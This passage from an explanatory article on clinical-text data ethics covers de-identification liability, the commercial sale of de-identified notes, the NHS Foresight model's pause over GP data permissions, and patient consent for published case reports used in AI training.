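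Jiang and colleagues, who ran the NYU re-identification experiment, think hospitals expect too much of de-identification software. They want technical safeguards "reinforced by legal liability and social contracts". This would mean stricter vetting for riskier data, regular audits by trusted third parties, and digital watermarks to help trace leaked copies. Hospitals would also have to show that a release had enough scientific value to justify the privacy risk. Jiang and colleagues would apply the same precautions to models trained on de-identified or synthetic notes.

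These proposals don't depend on the re-identification rate in the NYU experiment, because any database with some remaining risk needs a way to deal with misuse. But Jiang and colleagues do not settle who should be liable if a patient is harmed. It could be the hospital that missed an identifier, the user who shared the file or the developer who published a model. They also call for a right to know how others use one's data, which is weaker than a right to refuse.

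### The sale of de-identified notes

In June 2025, HealthVerity launched HealthVerity Notes, the product drawn from 2.5 billion notes, for "research and commercial use". It offers the notes to drug companies and other life sciences customers for purposes ranging from monitoring drug safety to commercial analytics. Customers can link the notes to insurance claims, coded records and laboratory data through HealthVerity's own patient identifiers. Like MIMIC's links to coded records, these links also help anyone trying to identify a patient.

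HealthVerity also offers its de-identification technology to organisations that hold patient data, so that they can "commercialize a wider range of free-text documents". A hospital could earn money from discharge summaries it would otherwise keep only for care. The launch announcement does not mention patients' consent or payment to them.

Larson and colleagues would allow a hospital to recover the cost of preparing data, but they consider it unethical to charge more than that, especially for exclusive access. That cost can still be substantial when people check every report by hand, as they did for CheXpert Plus. Larson and colleagues object less to companies earning money from products they develop with the data.

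This distinction is appealing because a useful product can benefit patients, while a fee for access mainly benefits the seller. But it would still let a company make large profits from a model trained on notes that it got almost free. Strain, who chairs the board of science at the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, objects to that kind of outcome in *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty*, and warns against the NHS becoming "a publicly funded data generator for privately controlled intelligence platforms". A public health service could charge companies more, take a share of their profits or require cheap access to the finished product. Each would return some of the value to the public, but charging more would conflict with the rule against selling data above cost.

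Paying patients individually would probably achieve little. If buyers spent $1 billion on 2.5 billion notes and all of it went to patients, they would receive 40 cents per note. Payment would not count as consent unless the patient could refuse it and keep the note out of the sale.

Jiang and colleagues are more concerned about incentives. They describe de-identified notes as a multi-billion-dollar market, which gives hospitals a reason to avoid privacy measures that would make the notes less useful to buyers. A university that shares a database for free but gains publications and grants from its popularity could have the same incentive, though the incentive is stronger when a hospital's income depends directly on how much text it releases.

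### The pause of the NHS Foresight model

A dispute over permission can arise even when a model uses no clinicians' notes and no data has leaked. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers at two London universities trained it on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, covering more than 10 billion events such as admissions and diagnoses. The model learned from each patient's "coded medical history", according to a poster by Ellershaw, one of the researchers. The team hoped to add clinicians' notes later.

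The records and the model stayed in a secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but, according to NHS England, had no access to the data or the model.

However, the NHS had collected the GP data for Covid-19 research, which restricted their use. According to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said in June 2025 that they had not known NHS England was using the data to train an AI model. Their joint committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause while its data protection officer carried out a review.

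RCGP (2025) said patients must be able to trust that nobody is using their data "beyond what they've given permission for". However, the NHS had collected the GP data under a government direction, not by asking each patient. The doctors objected that training a general model might go beyond the purpose for which practices had supplied the records, a concern that better de-identification would not have resolved.

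NHS England's page, last edited in July 2025, describes the project as paused. It remains paused, according to medConfidential's post *The Adolescent Health Study*, written after the researchers released a preprint in August 2026. medConfidential also reports that the regulator found NHS England, rather than the research charity Health Data Research UK, legally responsible for the data, and that this removed the basis of the complaint. The group argues that the preprint contradicts what the charity told the regulator, and says the researchers have not submitted the project for approval since the pause. medConfidential briefed the regulator during the investigation and is a fierce critic of the charity, so its account is not neutral.

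The government has since opened the Covid data to other research. When it announced the plan, doctors' representatives warned that reusing the data without asking patients could damage trust, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026) explains that NHS England must now share the coded GP data for wider health research if certain conditions are met. One is that patients have explicitly consented to the particular study receiving their data, as Pulse's *GP patient data to be made available for research on an opt-in* reports.

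The new rule suits studies whose volunteers have already agreed to share their GP records. It would not allow researchers to train another Foresight on the whole population, because most of the 57 million people never joined a study. NHS England values whole-population data because it includes minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets often miss. Requiring people to opt in would make permission clear but lose much of this benefit.

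### Consent for published case reports

Consent is a different question for collections such as E3C and PMC-Patients, because doctors usually ask patients before publishing a case report about them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends written consent if readers could identify the patient, and says the patient should see the manuscript first. Patients who agree on these terms accept that strangers will read about their illness, but nobody asked the patients in MIMIC to accept this.

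Agreeing to publication does not necessarily mean agreeing to model training. A patient who signed a consent form in 2005 probably expected a few hundred doctors to read the article. They could not have foreseen that a company would use it to train a chatbot, which might repeat the details to people who don't read medical journals.

Training on a published article usually adds less risk than training on a private note, because the article may already be easy to find online. The added risk is greater if the journal later withdraws the article at the patient's request, since the model may still reproduce it. Consent is also harder to establish when a report mentions relatives. If Mr. Graves agreed to a case report that included his daughter Joy's account of his palpitations, his signature would not show that she had agreed too.

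For future cases, journals could add a sentence to their consent forms explaining that companies may use the article to train AI models and that withdrawing it later might not remove it from those models. A patient could then refuse, or ask for changes to the most recognisable details. Tracing every patient in older reports would be impractical, and some have died, but developers could leave out articles that describe an identifiable person and honour removal requests in later versions of a collection.
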